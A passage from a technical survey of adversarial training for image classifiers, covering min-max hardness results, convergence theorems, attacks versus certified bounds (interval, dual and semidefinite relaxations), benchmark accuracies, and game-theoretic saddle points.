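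The difficulty depends on r. If the slope of the loss is at most G and r is below τ/G, every point is a local solution. If r is below √(2τ/H), Daskalakis and colleagues prove that a local solution always exists. If r is comparable to the size of the whole set, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard. Their example is (θ − δ)² with both numbers between 0 and 1. The minimizing player gains by moving θ toward δ, and the adversary gains by moving δ away from θ, so one of them can always gain by moving. Adversarial training doesn't need such an equilibrium because it minimizes φ(θ), which in this example is the larger of θ² and (1 − θ)² and has a minimum at θ = 0.5.

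Their main theorem shows that finding a solution is PPAD-complete in the range where solutions always exist but r is large enough to matter. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding an end of a path in an enormous set of one-way paths. Each point has at most one predecessor and one successor, and the problem supplies one point that has a successor but no predecessor. Another end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a game is in the same class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a bound that holds even if PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. An algorithm that can access the loss only by querying its values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/τ, H, G and the dimension.

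Their proof needs constraints that link the two players' choices, for instance by forcing δ to stay close to θ. Adversarial training has no such constraint, since the threat set is the same for all parameters. The difference matters because, as *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) points out, the proof covers even losses that are concave in δ. A polynomial number of queries is enough for such losses when the constraints don't link the players. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) had shown that if the linking constraints differ between the players, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear loss, which is linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed.

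Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) closed this gap in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They let each player choose numbers between 0 and 1 independently of the other, and prove that it is PPAD-hard to find a point where the adversary's first-order stationary condition (FOSC) and the corresponding quantity for the minimizing player are both at most τ. The FOSC is the largest gain that a straight-line approximation predicts.

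The earlier proofs used losses of the form F(θ)·(θ − δ), where F encodes a hard fixed-point problem. If δ is close to θ, the two players' gradients reduce to F and −F, and a local solution also solves the fixed-point problem. If δ can move away from θ, the first player's gradient gains an extra term and the encoding no longer works. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead use the distance between the players' variables to represent the values in a logical circuit, with a large distance for 1 and a small one for 0. They add many copies of each variable with different quadratic terms, so that in some copies these terms nearly cancel the extra gradient term. A local solution must then solve either the circuit or, where the circuit fails, a second hard problem encoded in the loss.

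Two further results followed within months. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* proves an exponential lower bound on queries for separate constraints, without assuming that PPAD is hard. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem stays PPAD-hard even for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

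These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every smooth loss. A method that exploits the structure of network losses could still be fast, since a hard quadratic polynomial need not be the training loss of any classifier on any data. The theorems also concern pairs (θ, δ) in local balance, whereas adversarial training only needs a θ that does well against the worst δ. They still imply that smoothness alone can't explain why PGD training makes progress, so an explanation has to use a more specific property of the networks or the data.

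### Convergence with a strongly concave inner problem

Convergence theorems rely on assumptions that remove the difficulty of the problem. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* makes three assumptions. The first is that the gradients of the loss change by at most a fixed amount per unit change in θ or in the input. The second is that the parameter gradient has a variance of at most σ² across random batches. The third is that the loss is strongly concave in the input over each ball, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction by at least μ > 0.

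Let A bound how fast the parameter gradient changes with θ, and let M bound both how fast it changes with the input and how fast the input gradient changes with θ. Let D be the gap between the initial worst-case training loss and its minimum, and suppose that the attack always reaches a FOSC of at most c. With a suitable step size, the average squared length of the gradient of the worst-case loss over T steps is at most

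4σ√(KD/T) + 2M²c/μ, where K = A + M²/μ

The first term vanishes as training goes on, but the second remains because the attacks are imperfect. With M = 1, μ = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the second term is 0.2, so the theorem cannot guarantee a typical gradient length below about 0.45, however long training lasts.

The proof uses strong concavity first to show that the maximizer is unique and moves by at most M/μ per unit change in θ, so the worst-case loss has no kinks. For example, the loss θδ − μδ²/2 has its maximizer at δ = θ/μ, and the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = θ²/(2μ) as long as that maximizer lies inside the threat set. As μ approaches zero, the curvature 1/μ grows without limit and φ approaches a function with a kink at θ = 0. The proof also uses strong concavity to show that an attack with FOSC at most c is within √(c/μ) of the maximizer, so the gradient error is at most M√(c/μ).

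A strongly concave function has exactly one maximizer in a ball. Mądry and colleagues found many separate maximizers with 100,000 restarts, so the assumption of strong concavity fails for the networks they tested. The paper that makes this assumption defends it by citing Sinha and colleagues, but its training algorithm doesn't include their penalty on the size of the change to the input. The algorithm also caps the number of attack steps, so it can't ensure that every attack reaches the required FOSC.

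### Very wide networks

A second group of theorems assumes an extremely wide network, which makes the problem nearly convex in θ. Suppose m hidden units feed an output scaled by 1/√m. To change the output by about 1, each unit's weights need to move only about 1/√m. The nonlinear part of the change is then about (1/√m) × m × (1/√m)² = 1/√m, or 1% of the change for 10,000 units. Near its random starting point, such a network is almost linear in its parameters, so its loss is almost convex in θ for any fixed change to the input.

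Ruiqi Gao and colleagues (2019) used this regime to prove that adversarial training reaches a small robust training error. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) states that the result needs a smooth activation function, a particular initialization, and a width and total computation that grow exponentially with the input dimension. Even a width of 1.01 to the power of the dimension would mean about 2 × 10¹³ units for a CIFAR-10 network, which has 3,072 inputs. A 2020 result by Yi Zhang and colleagues covers ReLU networks with polynomial width.

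The robust error in these theorems is the error under the attack used in training. Because of convexity in θ, the training loss on the attacked inputs at each step exceeds the loss of any fixed comparison network on the same inputs by at most an amount that gradient descent controls. Averaging over the steps shows that training does almost as well as the best comparison network does in its own worst case. The argument requires only that each attack stay in the threat set, so it also holds for weak attacks such as FGSM, which gave no protection against PGD in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Guaranteeing true robustness requires the further assumption that the attack finds the maximum.

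### Two-layer networks on separable data

Mianjy and Arora analyse the attack as well as the training. They study a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which pass on positive values and multiply negative ones by a slope α between 0 and 1. Training changes only the hidden layer and uses a new random example at each step. The threat set is an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. They assume the data are linearly separable with a margin γ larger than ε, meaning that some unit vector v satisfies y v·x ≥ γ for every example x with label y. The network can have any width and any initialization of bounded size.

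Their attack replaces the cross-entropy ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the signed score, with its reflection −ln(1 + e^s). Both fall as s rises, so they have the same maximizers, but their slopes differ. At s = 5, where the network is confidently right, the slope has size 0.007 for the cross-entropy and 0.993 for the reflected loss. The reflected loss is therefore steepest on the inputs that are hardest to attack. In their experiments the replacement made no significant difference to test performance, which suggests that its main use is in the proof.

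If a sufficiently strong attack on an input exists, PGD provably finds a comparable one. The probability that the network gives the wrong label under the best attack is at most twice the probability under PGD's attack, plus a term inversely proportional to the number of attack steps.

The analysis of training uses separability to show that every allowed change leaves y v·(x + δ) at γ − ε or more. Each update therefore moves the weights towards a robust solution built from v, by at least a fixed fraction of the probability of error. The slope α keeps some gradient flowing through every unit. The total length of the weights grows only about as the square root of the number of steps, so if errors stayed frequent, the progress along v would exceed the total length, which is impossible.

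In the linear case, α = 1, the theorem guarantees an expected robust error of at most 2q on new data within 128(R + ε)²/((γ − ε)²q²) steps, where R bounds the length of the inputs. With R = 1, γ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.05, this guarantees an expected robust error of at most 10% within about 6.2 million steps. For smaller α, the bound on the number of steps grows as 1/α².

For α below 1, the theorem counts an error only if the adversary pushes the signed score, computed with weights normalized to length 1, below −β. If the output weights have the standard scaling of 1/√m, β must be at least 2ε(1 − α). For ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, this minimum is 0.18, while the largest possible score for an input of length 1 is 1. Smaller output weights allow β to be as small as desired, but they shrink all the scores in the same proportion, so the threshold is no smaller relative to the scores.

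Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that data of this kind don't need a nonlinear network, since the linear classifier v is already robust. Their theorem shows that adversarial training of a small network can match a solution that linear training also finds. Charles and colleagues showed the linear result for separable data. The theorem doesn't cover photographs, which linear classifiers of raw pixels classify poorly even without an attack.

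### Non-convex concave methods in 2025 and 2026

Much current work on min-max algorithms allows the network to be nonconvex in θ but assumes that the inner problem is concave. The worst-case loss φ can still have kinks, and its gradient need not be small near a minimum at a kink. For example, φ(θ) = |θ| has slope 1 at θ = 0.001, although the minimum is at 0. Researchers therefore look for points where the gradient of the Moreau envelope is small. The envelope is a smoothed version of φ whose value at θ is the minimum over u of φ(u) plus a multiple of the squared distance from u to θ. In the example, with φ(u) + (u − θ)², the best u is 0 and the envelope's gradient is 0.002. A small envelope gradient means that θ is close to a nearly stationary point of φ.

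Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, present a method that reaches an envelope gradient of size τ with a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/τ³, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires 1,000 times as many evaluations. If the inner problem is strongly concave, it requires only 100 times as many. The method adds a quadratic term around a moving reference point to make the problem convex in θ, and subtracts a small quadratic term to make it strongly concave for the adversary. It moves the reference point at every step, without first solving the resulting problem. They also prove that no method in a broad class of gradient algorithms can improve these rates.

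The theorem requires concavity, which a network's loss over a ball of images doesn't have. Replacing the ball with a finite list of candidate images avoids the problem. Each candidate j gets a weight uⱼ, and the adversary chooses nonnegative weights that sum to 1 to maximize the weighted sum of the losses. This sum is linear in the weights, and therefore concave, and its maximum equals the largest loss among the candidates. However, the list would have to cover the ball to represent it, and an ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners alone.

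Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 20 MNIST digits with ten fixed candidate images each and a network of 11,978 parameters. It reached the target tolerance after 6,099 gradient evaluations, or 4,807 with a special starting phase, while the best earlier method needed 6,882. All 20 digits share one set of weights on the candidates, which weakens the adversary further. Suppose one image has losses of 2 and 0 on its two candidates and another has 0 and 2. An adversary who chooses for each image separately achieves an average loss of 2, but one who must choose the same candidate number for both achieves only 1. Zhang and colleagues state that the test measures optimization speed, not robustness to unrestricted changes, and that their theory does not cover the network because it uses ReLU and max-pooling units. *A Retraction-free Method for Nonsmooth Minimax Optimization over a Compact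 Manifold* (2025) also shares one set of weights across all images in its tests on five image datasets.

Another approach replaces the ball with a penalty. *A Homogeneous Second-Order Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Strongly Concave Minimax Problems* (2026) trains on MNIST with the inner objective

L(θ, x + δ, y) − 2‖δ‖₂²

If the curvature of the loss in the input is at most H, subtracting λ‖δ‖₂² makes the objective strongly concave whenever λ is larger than H/2, so λ = 2 is enough for curvatures below 4. A ReLU network can have an upward kink, which no such penalty can make concave. The test uses a smooth sigmoid activation, in a network with a single filter and a ten-class output layer. Its adversary has no fixed budget and may make any change that raises the loss by more than the penalty. The result still bounds the worst-case loss over changes of Euclidean length up to ρ, which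 is at most the penalized maximum plus 2ρ². For ρ = 0.5 this adds 0.5, which is a lot when a loss of 0.69 can already mean an error.

Some papers name adversarial training as a motivation but test something else. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Updates for the Win*, prove convergence without tuning the step sizes to unknown constants, again for strongly concave inner problems. Their experiments cover distributionally robust image classification, language-model pretraining and generative adversarial networks. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) addresses the nonconvex-nonconcave case, but its version of adversarial training uses one shared perturbation instead of a separate one for each image.

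### The distance from trained networks

Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network violates the conditions of all these convergence theorems. It has ReLU units, many maximizers per image, and a width far below exponential, and no linear classifier separates its data with a useful margin. Yet PGD training made the network fit nearly all of its attacked training images. The hardness theorems don't rule this out, because they concern worst-case loss functions, but the convergence theorems don't explain it.

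Even if a network met the assumptions, most of the guarantees would ensure only a small gradient. A classifier that gives the same output for every input is useless but can have a zero gradient. Liu and colleagues' one-weight example ends at such a point when the budget is large, so training there could provably converge to a model that has learned nothing.

The wide network's remaining errors were mostly on new images, which a proof about the training loss doesn't cover. Of the theorems above, only the one by Mianjy and Arora bounds the error on new data, and it assumes that a robust linear classifier exists.

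## Attacks and certificates: bounding the worst case from below and above

Researchers can bound the worst-case loss of a trained network from below and above, although no theorem gives its value. An attack produces one allowed change to the input. The loss at that change can't exceed the maximum over the threat set, so every attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A certificate gives an upper bound, which the loss can't exceed anywhere in the threat set.

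The same logic applies to counting errors. An image is vulnerable if an attack finds an allowed change that makes the network misclassify it, and safe if a certificate proves that the correct class keeps the highest score under every allowed change. An image with neither remains undecided.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) reports both bounds on the worst-case error of an MNIST network with ε = 0.1. The network misclassified 1.80% of the clean test digits and 4.11% under PGD, and the certificate proved that no attack within ε could push the error above 5.82%. Of the 10,000 test digits, 411 are vulnerable, 9,418 are safe and 171 are undecided. A stronger attack might succeed on some of the 171, and a tighter certificate might prove some of them safe.

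For a network of the same design with ordinary training, PGD caused an error rate of 81.68% and the certificate covered no digits, so the upper bound was 100%. That bound is valid but trivial, leaving the attack as the only source of information, and the attack leaves 1,832 digits undecided.

### The 2018 audit of published defences

A defence can lower the measured error by making the network robust or by making the attack miss adversarial examples that still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) checked which had happened in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine claimed, without proof, robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network.

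Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which give the attacker no useful gradient to follow. Some defences processed the image with a step that has no meaningful derivative. Others made random choices at test time, so the gradient changed with every run, or passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The network still misclassified some inputs in the threat set, but PGD could no longer find them.

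Athalye and colleagues estimated usable gradients, for example by averaging over the random choices, and attacked each defence again within its paper's own threat set. Six of the seven defences fell to 9% accuracy or less, and the seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. These figures are for the defences without the adversarial training that some papers had combined with them.

The audit also lists warning signs of a weak attack, most of which follow from the definition of a maximum. A larger ε can't raise the true robust accuracy, and a large enough ε should bring it to zero. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and a multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single step. Random sampling shouldn't find errors where a gradient attack finds none. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network had shown one of these signs, since it was far more accurate against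 attacks that used its own gradient than against attacks that used another network's.

PGD training was one of the two defences without obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, in line with the original claim. They consider the result genuine because their gradient-based attacks succeeded on some of the images, so the gradients were informative, and because the original evaluation had already tested for all the warning signs. PGD training also changes only the network's weights, using an iterative attack much like the one later used to test it, so it adds nothing that an attacker could bypass.

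The other defence of this kind, a variant of adversarial training, kept 15% accuracy at about half the budget. Training against an iterative attack therefore held up much better than hiding the gradient, but the audit did not prove anything about the true maximum. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because a single successful one refutes the defence.

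### The public challenge networks and AutoAttack

Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their networks. At first they kept the weights secret, so attackers had to work on substitute networks. The most successful of these attacks on CIFAR-10 reduced the network's accuracy to 63.39%. They released the weights in late 2017, and the project pages *MNIST challenge* (2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) list later results.

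In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every network. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different loss functions. Another looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the last uses random search without gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as vulnerable if any of the four succeeds. Since each attack gives a lower bound on the error, the combination does too, and its bound is at least as tight as the best of the four.

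| Attack | Year | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest PGD attack in the original paper | 2017 | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on the released network | 2017 | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Best entry on the project page by August 2018 | 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| Last record on the MNIST page | 2021 | 88.00% | |

The original 45.8% had thus fallen to 44.04%, a drop of 1.8 percentage points. The released CIFAR-10 network probably comes from a different training run than the paper's, since its clean accuracy is 87.14% instead of 87.3%. Measured from the released network's own first figure of 47.04%, the drop is 3.0 points. MultiTargeted, which aims each restart at a different wrong class, had reached 44.03% in 2019, one image fewer than AutoAttack. The agreement between two rather different attacks is good evidence that a stronger attack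 would lower the figure only slightly, although both could miss the same adversarial examples.

On MNIST, gradients were less useful for finding attacks. Random search alone lowered the released network's accuracy to 88.56%, while each version of Auto-PGD lowered it only to 90.57%. On CIFAR-10, the better version of Auto-PGD was the stronger attack, lowering accuracy to 44.28%, compared with 53.10% for random search. The conjecture that PGD is about as strong as any gradient-based attack may well hold for the MNIST network, but that network was less robust than gradient-based attacks indicated.

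Most other defences lost more accuracy. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, and for all but one they measured a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Several of these had used some form of adversarial training, so adversarial training does not by itself make a reported accuracy reliable.

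AutoAttack can miss errors too. RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack but ranks networks by their best known robust accuracy, which is lower where someone has found a stronger attack. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy is 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when the attacker also uses adversarial examples from a related network.

### Interval bounds

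Exact verification is NP-complete, and according to *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), the exact methods of the time could take several hours or more to verify one input to a network with a few hundred hidden units. Replacing the inner maximum with a quantity that is easy to compute and never smaller gives an upper bound on the error.

Interval bounds are the simplest such quantity. They track the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, one layer at a time. Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes. The units compute

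h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and the margin, the score of the correct class minus that of the wrong one, is m = h₁ − h₂ + 3. The network is right whenever m is positive. Let the input be (4, 2) and let the adversary change each number by up to 2, so that x₁ lies between 2 and 6 and x₂ between 0 and 4.

| Quantity | Clean value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 6 | 2 | 10 |
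| x₁ − x₂ | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| h₁ | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| h₂ | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| m | 7 | 2 − 6 + 3 = −1 | 10 − 0 + 3 = 13 |

The lowest margin combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. Because it is negative, the interval bound can't certify this input.

The input is safe. When x₁ is at least x₂, the margin equals 2x₂ + 3, which is never below 3. When x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second unit is off and the margin is above 7, so the true minimum is 3. The interval bound is looser because it treats the two units as independent. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 2 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 6, so no single input attains both.

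### Wong and Kolter's dual bound

Wong and Kolter keep track of the connection between units by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. The input to h₂, written b = x₁ − x₂, lies between −2 and 6. Over that range the ReLU never rises above the line joining its two end points:

h₂ ≤ 0.75b + 1.5

The first unit is always on, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. Substituting both into the margin gives

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 1.5 + 3 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 1.5

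The right-hand side is a linear model, so the worst change has an exact formula. Its value at the clean input is 6, the ℓ1 norm of its weights is 2, and the budget is 2, so the margin is at least 6 − 2 × 2 = 2. This bound is below the true minimum of 3, but it is positive, which is enough to certify the input.

In general, a ReLU unit whose input ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, has an upper line of slope u/(u − l) and a choice of lower lines. A linear program gives the best bound these lines allow. Solving one for every image and every wrong class would be far too slow, so Wong and Kolter use its dual, which robust optimizers had already used for uncertain constraints. Any permitted choice of the dual variables gives a valid bound, just as any permitted values of p and the q's bounded the workshop's overrun.

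The dual of this linear program has the structure of a network that runs backwards, much like backpropagation. Wong and Kolter set the dual variables with a simple formula instead of optimizing them, so a single backward pass computes the bound. The calculation needs l and u for every unit, which they compute layer by layer with the same method. Interval bounds are enough for the first layer because each unit is a linear function of the input, which makes its interval exact.

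Training minimizes the resulting bound on the loss. The table gives error rates for networks with this training, next to the clean error of the same design after ordinary training:

| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean | Certified training, clean | Certified training, PGD | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), ε = 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
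| Human activity recognition, ε = 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

On the activity data the two bounds differ by only 0.4 points, so the true robust error is known almost exactly. But the method needs a pass through the network for each number in the input, and further passes for each hidden unit whose range includes zero. The MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

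The certificate can also be used after training, when the correct label of a new input is unknown. If it shows that the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball around the input, the input can't be an adversarially changed version of an image that the network classifies correctly. Flagging every input that fails this check catches every such adversarial input, but also some harmless ones.

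### The semidefinite bound

Raghunathan and colleagues worked out a different bound at the same time, for networks with one hidden layer. Changing each input coordinate by at most ε changes the margin by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient anywhere in the ball. FGSM, by contrast, uses only the gradient at the clean input.

In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through the slope of each unit, which is 0 or 1 for a ReLU. Raghunathan and colleagues allow any combination of slopes, including combinations that no input produces. In the small example, this does not loosen the bound. With slopes s₁ and s₂, the gradient of the margin is (s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂), whose ℓ1 norm is at most 2, so the margin is at least 7 − 2 × 2 = 3.

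For a large network, finding the worst slopes is intractable, because it requires maximizing a sum of products of numbers between −1 and 1. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each number with a vector of length at most 1 and each product with an inner product. The new problem is convex, and its maximum is at least as large as the original, since numbers are a special case of vectors.

In the example, let e be a vector of length 1 that stands for the constant 1, and rescale the slopes to vectors t₁ and t₂ of length at most 1. The quantity to maximize is then

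½( ‖t₁ − t₂‖ + ‖2e + t₁ + t₂‖ )

If t₁ and t₂ are numbers, they either agree, which makes the first term zero, or disagree, which makes their sum zero. Both cases give 2. If they are vectors, they can be at right angles, 45 degrees on either side of e, which makes the expression 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The guaranteed margin then falls to 7 − 2(1 + √2), or about 2.17.

| Method | Guaranteed margin | Upper bound on the cross-entropy |
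|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | 3 | 0.05 |
| Semidefinite bound | 2.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear bound | 2 | 0.13 |
| Interval bound | −1 | 1.31 |

Whether the semidefinite or the linear bound is tighter can differ for other networks. The semidefinite term in this method depends only on the weights, so it needs to be calculated only once for all inputs, but for the same reason it can't take into account that a unit is always on near a particular image.

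On MNIST with ε = 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with 4.2% clean error and proved that no attack could raise its error above 35%. Wong and Kolter reduced this certified error to 5.82%, largely because their method also handles deeper networks with convolutional layers. On the small networks that Raghunathan and colleagues had studied, Wong and Kolter's certified error was still lower than theirs, but their clean error was higher.

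A later bound by the same group, presented in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), applies to any ReLU network, not only those with one hidden layer. It gives useful guarantees for three networks trained without it, whereas earlier relaxations were loose on such networks. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proves that, for a least-squares version of the attack problem, this kind of certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions. With several hidden layers it is usually conservative.

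### Training on an upper bound

Certified training is a min-max method too. Let Z(x) be the set of output scores that a relaxation allows for the input x. It contains the true output for every allowed change, and usually other scores that no input produces. Training then solves

min over θ of E[ max over z in Z(x) of L(z, y) ]

where L(z, y) is the loss of the scores z for the label y. The adversary picks scores instead of a change to the image, from a set that is larger than necessary but simple enough to handle. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had made the same kind of exchange when they chose uncertainty sets partly for tractability. As before, a small average loss limits the share of vulnerable inputs, but this time the conclusion doesn't depend on how well an attack worked.

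PGD training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that this is riskier than minimizing an upper bound, because a loose lower bound understates the worst-case loss and so steers the optimizer toward parameters at which the attack fails. Training on FGSM examples had gone wrong in this way. Minimizing an upper bound instead steers the optimizer away from parameters where the bound is loose, because there it overstates the loss.

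The drawback of this safety is that the optimizer also moves away from robust networks that the bound can't certify. The small network's loss is at most 0.05 under every allowed change, but interval training would treat it as 1.31 and alter the weights. While both units are on, raising x₁ raises h₁ and h₂ equally, and the two effects cancel in the margin. The interval bound ignores this cancellation and adds up the absolute sizes of all paths from input to output, which gives 4, while the true sensitivity is 2.

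A network that compares features depends on such cancellations. Training on interval bounds discourages them, which limits the functions the network can represent and lowers its clean accuracy. Training with the tighter dual bound more than doubled the clean error on Fashion-MNIST. Part of the loss would occur with any method, since exact worst-case training also lowers clean accuracy.

### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

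In experiments, networks trained on interval bounds have often reached a higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter linear relaxations, even though one would expect a tighter bound to make a better training objective.

How loose a bound is depends on the network. Wong and Kolter's bound certified nothing on the ordinary MNIST network but came within two percentage points of the PGD result on the network trained with it. Training with interval bounds likewise produces weights for which those bounds are fairly tight, so their looseness on other networks is less of a problem.

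In 2021, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues traced the advantage of interval bounds over linear relaxations in training to how the bounds respond when the weights change. An interval bound is built from the absolute values of the weights and clipping at zero, so it changes continuously and in a fairly simple way. A linear relaxation also contains the ratio u/(u − l) for each uncertain unit. In a deep network these ratios multiply across layers, and each depends on bounds from the layers before it. The resulting loss can be so sensitive to the weights that a gradient step of ordinary size doesn't lower it reliably.

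Some relaxations give bounds that jump when the weights change slightly. One common rule chooses between the lower lines h ≥ 0 and h ≥ b, where b is the unit's input, by picking the one that leaves the smaller area under the upper line. If b ranges from −3 to 3.01, the rule picks h ≥ b, which guarantees only that h is at least −3. If a small change in the weights lowers the upper end to 2.99, the rule picks h ≥ 0, and the guarantee rises by 3. The gradient does not reflect such a jump, so training needs a bound that gradient descent can optimize, as well as one that is tight at fixed weights.

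### Attacked and certified accuracy in 2026

In April 2026, the top network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for ε = 8/255 had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. Its training included 300 million synthetic images. The only entry with a stated certificate is a small network from 2020, with 44.73% accuracy on clean images, 32.64% under attack and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. RobustBench focuses on accuracy under attack and refers readers elsewhere for certified methods, so 32.24% is not the current certified record.

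## Game theory and optimal transport: when the order of min and max matters

Attacks and certificates bound the worst-case loss of one trained network. Game theory can give a lower bound that holds for every classifier, by having the adversary commit to an attack before the trainer chooses a model. Committing first never helps the adversary, so the lowest loss the trainer can reach against that attack is a lower bound on the worst-case loss of any classifier. The best such bound equals the true minimum only if the order of the moves doesn't matter.

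### Saddle points and the duality gap

Let the trainer choose θ and the adversary choose δ, where δ now stands for a complete rule that assigns a change to every input. The trainer pays the loss V(θ, δ) and the adversary receives it, which makes the game zero-sum. For any such game,

max over δ of [ min over θ of V(θ, δ) ] ≤ min over θ of [ max over δ of V(θ, δ) ]

The reason is that for any model θ′ and attack δ′, the smallest loss that any model has against δ′ is at most V(θ′, δ′), which is at most the largest loss of θ′ against any attack. This holds for every pair, so it holds when the adversary commits to the δ′ that maximizes the first of these losses and the trainer commits to the θ′ that minimizes the last. The difference between those two optimized losses is the duality gap.

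Suppose there are two models and two attacks, with these losses:

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smallest | 0.1 | 0.3 | |

If the trainer moves first, they pick B and the loss is 0.7. If the adversary moves first, they pick change 2, the trainer replies with B, and the loss is 0.3. The difference between the two losses, 0.4, is the duality gap.

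A saddle point is a pair (θ\*, δ\*) from which neither player gains by moving alone:

V(θ\*, δ) ≤ V(θ\*, δ\*) ≤ V(θ, δ\*) for every θ and δ

Game theorists call a saddle point a pure Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game. One exists exactly when the min-max and the max-min are both attained and are equal. The game in the table has none. If the trainer uses A, the adversary chooses change 2. The trainer then switches to B, the adversary switches to change 1, and the trainer returns to A.

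Randomizing closes the gap. If the trainer draws A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, the expected loss is 0.5 under either change. If the adversary uses each change half the time, both models have an expected loss of 0.5. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has such an equilibrium in random strategies. The trainer benefits only if the adversary must choose before the draw. An adversary who sees which model was drawn causes an average loss of 0.77, which is worse for the trainer than always using B.

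"Saddle-point formulation" is therefore a loose name for the objective of Mądry and colleagues. The adversary moves second, and the solution is the θ with the lowest worst-case loss, whether or not a saddle point exists. In the table the solution is B, although another choice would do better against the change that hurts B most. At a true saddle point, the robust model would also minimize the ordinary training loss on one fixed set of attacked data. Having the adversary move second suits security because an attacker can usually study a finished model.

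### Randomized classifiers

Whether adversarial training has a saddle point depends on which classifiers and attacks are allowed. Suppose the inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, normally distributed around −1 and 1 with standard deviation 1, and the adversary can move each input by at most ε = 0.5. Classifying inputs by their sign gives an error of 15.9%. If the adversary moves every input 0.5 towards the other class, the means become −0.5 and 0.5 and the error rises to 30.9%. The sign rule is still the best classifier for the moved data, and no allowed attack raises its error further, so the sign rule and this attack form a saddle point.

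Now suppose that the adversary is penalized for each attack and moves an input only if doing so changes the prediction from right to wrong. It moves only the correctly classified inputs within 0.5 of zero, just far enough to cross it. This takes every negative-class input out of the interval between −0.5 and 0, leaving only positive-class inputs there. A trainer who sees this would predict the positive class in that interval, so the sign rule is no longer a best reply.

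Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, define an equilibrium as a classifier and an attack that are each optimal against the other. According to Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Pinot et al. show that no such equilibrium exists when both players are deterministic, and their key assumption is that the adversary does not attack when the prediction would stay the same. Standard adversarial training does not restrict the adversary in this way.

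For two classes, Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog proved in 2021 that a pure equilibrium exists when the loss counts errors and the classifier may be any function. Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed extended the existence and min-max results to surrogate losses in 2022. Neither theorem covers a fixed neural network architecture, which can represent only some functions.

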